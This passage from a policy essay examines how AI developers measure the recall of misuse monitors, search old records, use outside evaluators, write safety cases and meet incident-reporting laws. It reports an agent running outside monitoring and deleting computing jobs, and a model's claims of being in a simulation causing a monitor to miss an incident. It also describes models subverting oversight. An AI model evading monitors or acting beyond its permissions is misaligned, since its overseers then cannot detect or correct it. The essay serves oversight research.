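The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to catch a case because A caught it. This is usually false, since a blatant case is easier for both. Suppose there were another 60 frauds in a language that neither monitor handles. The counts of 40, 30 and 12 would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 100, but the true total would be 160. A's recall would be 25%, not the 40% that the calculation suggests. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimated total too low and both monitors look better than they are. (The opposite error is possible if the monitors specialise. When one reads mostly English and the other mostly Polish, they share few cases and the estimated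 total is too high.)

The two monitors should work as differently as possible. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier agreed less about which jailbreak attempts were harmful than two separate classifiers did. A probe and a classifier are therefore the better pair for this purpose, though they were trained on similar examples and probably still miss some of the same harmful attempts.

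Both monitors also have to examine the same traffic independently, which they don't do in a cascade. If the first monitor finds 40 cases and the second receives only those and confirms 30, the formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 30 = 40, which would mean the first monitor missed nothing.

Employees can serve as the second detector. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence of perfect recall if employees notice only the obvious cases.

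### Searching old records

Developers can find incidents that earlier monitors missed by running improved monitors on old records. After discovering a fourth break-in that its July search had missed, Anthropic widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

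Finding the four incidents again works like a small planted test. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search with 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time. Staff also knew what these incidents looked like when they designed the search. The first scan would have missed a serious failure that showed no sign of internet access.

A developer can also replay known incidents to test its current monitors. Anthropic's newest offline monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 but would have caught the others it tested. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic regards that incident as the most worrying of the four, so simply counting the incidents caught would overstate the monitors' performance.

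The classifiers had recorded nothing on the contractor platforms, so Anthropic could count high-risk transcripts there only by reviewing the raw text. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 on everything people had typed on those platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Some of these flags may be false alarms, and the count leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed.

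These searches can cover only the records a developer has kept. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the search that began on 23 July could not have found a break-in from April. Deletion can also make misuse seem to have just started. A new monitor might find ten cases from the past month and none from before that because the developer has deleted the evidence of earlier cases.

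Keeping only the exchanges that the old monitor flagged saves storage and protects privacy, but searching them can't measure recall because the developer has deleted the cases the monitor missed. A compromise is to also keep a small random sample of the unflagged exchanges. A 1% sample would contain few serious failures, but it could reveal a common kind of misuse that the old monitor never caught.

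### What outsiders notice

Victims, journalists and other companies notice failures without relying on the developer's monitors, so their reports are a useful check on those monitors. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of failures that outsiders notice first. The first observer is known for seven of the eight 2026 incidents in the earlier table, and an outsider, Hugging Face, was first in only one of them.

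The one-in-seven figure understates how much developers depended on others. Anthropic began the review that uncovered the April break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and it found the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR. Outsiders therefore prompted or made at least three of the seven discoveries. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism of Anthropic's earlier monitoring seems fair, though the company has monitored these tests more closely since then.

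A lack of complaints from outsiders isn't reassuring either, since neither of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. If victims notice one break-in in ten, then in a year with five break-ins there is a 59% chance that all five go unnoticed.

People are much more likely to notice failures that cause visible damage. Rud.is describes an agent at Anthropic that ran outside the company's monitoring and that staff discovered only because it deleted a large number of computing jobs. An agent that had quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed. Outside reports therefore help estimate how many destructive failures a monitor misses, but they help little with distillation or the early stages of a weapons project, where nobody has yet suffered obvious harm.

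### Testers are not attackers

Almost all these methods rely on failures produced by people cooperating with the developer, or on failures that someone eventually found. Serious attackers, such as criminals and governments, don't cooperate, and they can spend longer than a bounty participant, hire better specialists, and keep a successful method secret for years. Recall against paid testers may therefore be a poor guide to recall against these attackers. Other attackers are less capable or less patient than the testers, and a monitor may do better against them.

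Developers can partly measure how much a monitor misses by repeating tests with new people and new methods. Repeating old attacks mostly shows whether the developer has fixed old problems. In 2025, Anthropic's release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system, but this doesn't show how it would handle an attack nobody had tried. If new testers find that a monitor's recall is 80% in December, down from 92% in September, the developer learns roughly how fast recall estimates go out of date.

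Each estimate should also have an expiry date. A developer might state that its current monitor caught 46 of 50 staged payment frauds between 1 and 14 September, and that the figure expires on 14 December, or earlier if the model, the monitor or its filters change. In 2025, Anthropic committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year and before releasing a significantly different model. A year is too long to rely on a recall estimate if the company regularly changes the filters.

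Repeated tests still can't measure recall against an attacker who is better than every tester. The METR employee found a strategy that Anthropic's monitor almost never caught, and someone with similar knowledge and a year to spend would presumably find others. A developer should assume that its monitor's recall against such an attacker is close to zero, and report this separately from its recall against ordinary criminals.

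## Showing outsiders that failures are absent

A developer that has measured its monitors' recall can judge how strongly a month without detected failures suggests that none occurred, but customers, governments and the public usually have only the developer's word. That word is weak evidence, even if everyone is honest, because the developer holds the logs, chooses the scenarios and benefits from a clean record.

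Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody seriously misused a model last year. If nobody did, the developer will report a clean year. If somebody did, the developer will still report a clean year 60% of the time, because it missed the misuse or defined it too narrowly. A clean report should therefore lower the outsider's estimate only from 20% to 13%. To lower it further, the outsider needs a reason to think the developer is more likely than this to report serious misuse when it happens.

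### What an outsider would have to see

An outsider would start with the list of failure scenarios, including who counts as an attacker. For each scenario, they would need the monitor's coverage, its measured recall, and the tests used to measure it. They would also need the incident records, including alarms that staff dismissed, and enough access to check a sample of all this against the raw data.

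Most of this would help an attacker too. If a developer published a recall of 20% for emails in Polish, the fraudster would know which language to use. Developers usually compromise by showing the details to a reviewer in confidence and publishing the reviewer's conclusions.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers, and interviews with key employees. In a review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) also assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were good, which helps readers who can't see the redacted text.

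Outsiders with access can produce figures that a developer hasn't published. In the summer of 2026, one researcher each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from its more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said in November that it monitors all internal use involving tools. The estimate and OpenAI's statement describe different dates, so both may be true, but only the estimate comes from outsiders. OpenAI also said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this.

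The terms of publication matter as much as evaluators' access. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't disclose that it had done so. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, unless noted, no redaction was important to its conclusions, and such a statement makes a redacted document much more useful.

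Anthropic has also published a review by Claude of part of the company's own risk assessment. The Next Web reports that Claude disclosed its conflict of interest and criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

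### Turning the evidence into an argument

Even with full access, a reviewer needs to know how the evidence is supposed to support the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did.

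*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a safety case might work for an AI assistant. A hypothetical developer pays red-teamers to find out how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers this effort would deter, and keeps updating the estimate while the assistant is in use.

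A simplified version for the weapons scenario, with invented numbers, might assume that 200 people a year would try to get a weapon with the model's help, and that without safeguards the model would raise each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is 0.8 extra successes a year. If the safeguards stop or deter 95% of these people, the figure falls to 0.04.

| Claim | Evidence | What a critic might ask |
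|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the model adds fewer than 0.05 successful attacks a year | The four claims below | Who decided that 0.05 is acceptable? |
| Without safeguards it would add 0.8 | Expert estimates, trials with volunteers | Does this include organised groups? |
| The safeguards stop or deter 95% of attempts | Red-teaming, planted tests | Were the testers as patient as a real attacker? |
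| Staff fix new jailbreaks before they help anyone much | Past repair times | What about jailbreaks that nobody shares? |
| Staff would notice if any of this changed | Live monitoring, repeated tests | Who can stop the service, and how fast? |

OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training in September 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company also intends to demand a safety case for how it monitors each type of workload, and its systems would shut down those that don't meet the standard. If OpenAI does this, the lack of a safety case would be enough to stop a workload.

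OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to assess four claims that could help make the case that failures are absent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, which are that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third is a claim of absence, and it depends heavily on the fourth.

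The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start with the conclusion and then look for support. In the example, the top claim holds only if the safeguards stop at least 93.75% of attempts. If the evidence is consistent with any rate from 80% to 99%, a team with a release date will be tempted to write 95%. At 90%, the expected number of extra attacks would be 0.08 and the case would fail.

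In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an unwritten assurance can be just as biased and is much harder to challenge. A critic who sees the 95% figure can ask where it came from. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the documents, but he wanted them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases". The format can help expose a bad argument, but only if someone with no stake in the conclusion can read it and ask for the evidence.

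### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must also specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and keep gathering evidence about risk after release. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, they have to justify why a model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which makes these reports similar to safety cases.

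The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

| What happened | Days after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

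The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a theft hurt nobody, the developer would still face the five-day deadline in Europe but would not have to file an incident report in California.

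SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework.

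New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Audits could fill the largest gap in the other rules, where the deadline runs only from when the developer knows about the failure. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in, and neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day deadline would have sped up the discovery. Developers with poor monitors also benefit from having less to report. An auditor could reduce this advantage by testing the monitors, but would achieve much less by checking only that the company had followed its own written procedures.

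Incident reports also go mainly to officials. California exempts them from public records requests but plans to publish anonymised annual summaries. Lawsuits may eventually reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

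OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). For now, outside access at the federal level depends on companies' promises. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

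### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further on 12 September, promising to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies had begun embedding evaluators by the end of November, but on quite different terms.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement, announced on 15 October. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of the four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November. The table compares them.

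| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI |
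| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain their effect |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours but gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships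 with the assessors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's work at OpenAI will also be narrower than METR had proposed. Still, it should be an improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when the outside researchers had six days on site. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors may have missed, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors themselves.

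Staff also need to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who has read the story may hesitate to tell an evaluator that a monitor doesn't work.

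The other concern is evaluators' financial ties to AI companies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture's ties are more of a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

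So far the programmes have provided little evidence about misuse by customers. In October and November, METR published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's embedded team can't see customer data, so it can't check directly how much misuse Anthropic's monitors miss in real conversations. SecureBio's ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons is the outside check closest to the weapons scenario, but it is one of the weakest, because SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs approval to publish.

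Evaluators could partly solve this problem without reading anyone's private conversations. SecureBio, for example, could run its own planted tests through ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team.

### How nuclear inspectors do it

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer precedent for claims that something is absent, because it has to judge whether a country has a secret nuclear programme.

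Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. They count and measure the material, compare it with the accounts, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. This can work well for declared material. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years.

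The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that accept it have to declare much more, including uranium mines, some research, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with as little as two hours'. They take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material, and the agency compares the country's declarations with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments.

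If the evaluation finds no sign of diverted material or of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA concludes that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a country without the Additional Protocol, it draws a conclusion only about declared material. Even among countries that have accepted both agreements, it has recently drawn the broader conclusion for only a little more than half. For the rest, it says its evaluation is continuing.

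AI developers could copy this restraint immediately. A company with good monitoring of its API and none on its contractor platforms could make a claim about the API and say that it can't yet make one about the whole company.

The inspectors' methods are harder to apply to AI. Plutonium is scarce and physical, so if eight kilograms go missing, the accounts no longer balance. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Swabs can reveal undeclared nuclear work, but a conversation about a pathogen may leave no trace outside the developer's own records. The IAEA also has a legal right of access, gets its money from member states rather than from the plants it inspects, and can report a country to the UN Security Council.

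*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies chips as something in AI that inspectors could count. Few companies can make advanced chips, which makes them easier to track than hidden data centres. But counting chips doesn't reveal what people ask a model to do. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring a model in use is difficult because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblowers, which have strong precedent and can help to verify a wide range of claims, so it matters who may talk to Apollo.

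### Which attackers did Anthropic promise to stop?

A dispute about Anthropic's security shows how much an outsider can establish without any of this access. In May 2025 the company began applying a standard that requires a model to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included corporate espionage teams, but the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

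Claude also runs in Amazon and Google data centres, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host it too. A critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own specialists could get physical access to the machines and probably extract the weights. The critic thought such a theft unlikely and didn't consider Anthropic reckless. He objected that Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for teams at its suppliers.

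Anthropic's staff gave answers that are hard to reconcile. A security executive said the standard applied to cloud partners in full and without exception, but that he couldn't discuss the specifics. Another employee said the critic's scenario was out of scope because people at a partner could count as insiders. He later explained that he meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded more broadly. He then said he believed the policy did cover partners' employees who had physical access but weren't authorised to access the weights, and that Anthropic was well protected against them.

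The disagreement was partly about wording. The critic thought the broad definition could exclude two or three thousand people from the standard, when he had expected 50 to 100. The employee replied that fewer people would be excluded outside Anthropic than inside it. Neither published a count. Anthropic would have had to say whether the standard covered an ordinary failure scenario that named the actor, such as a data centre manager at a cloud company acting on an executive's orders.

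The rest was about facts. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its own staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had examined the design and found no gaps. The critic replied that hardware rarely stays secure against an attacker with unlimited physical access. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which he read as a sign that data centres weren't yet secure enough. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows how the machines running Claude were set up.

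Anthropic couldn't have settled the dispute by publishing its alarm records, because the first signs of such a theft might appear in the cloud company's door logs and camera footage. An outsider would need access to those too, and METR's place inside Anthropic doesn't obviously provide it. The EU code's requirement to state which attackers a company's security is meant to stop would help with the question of scope. SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which came into force a few weeks after the dispute, gives California's attorney general a reason to ask about the facts. The critic had only the published policy and the answers Anthropic's staff chose to give, and both sides still thought they were right at the end.
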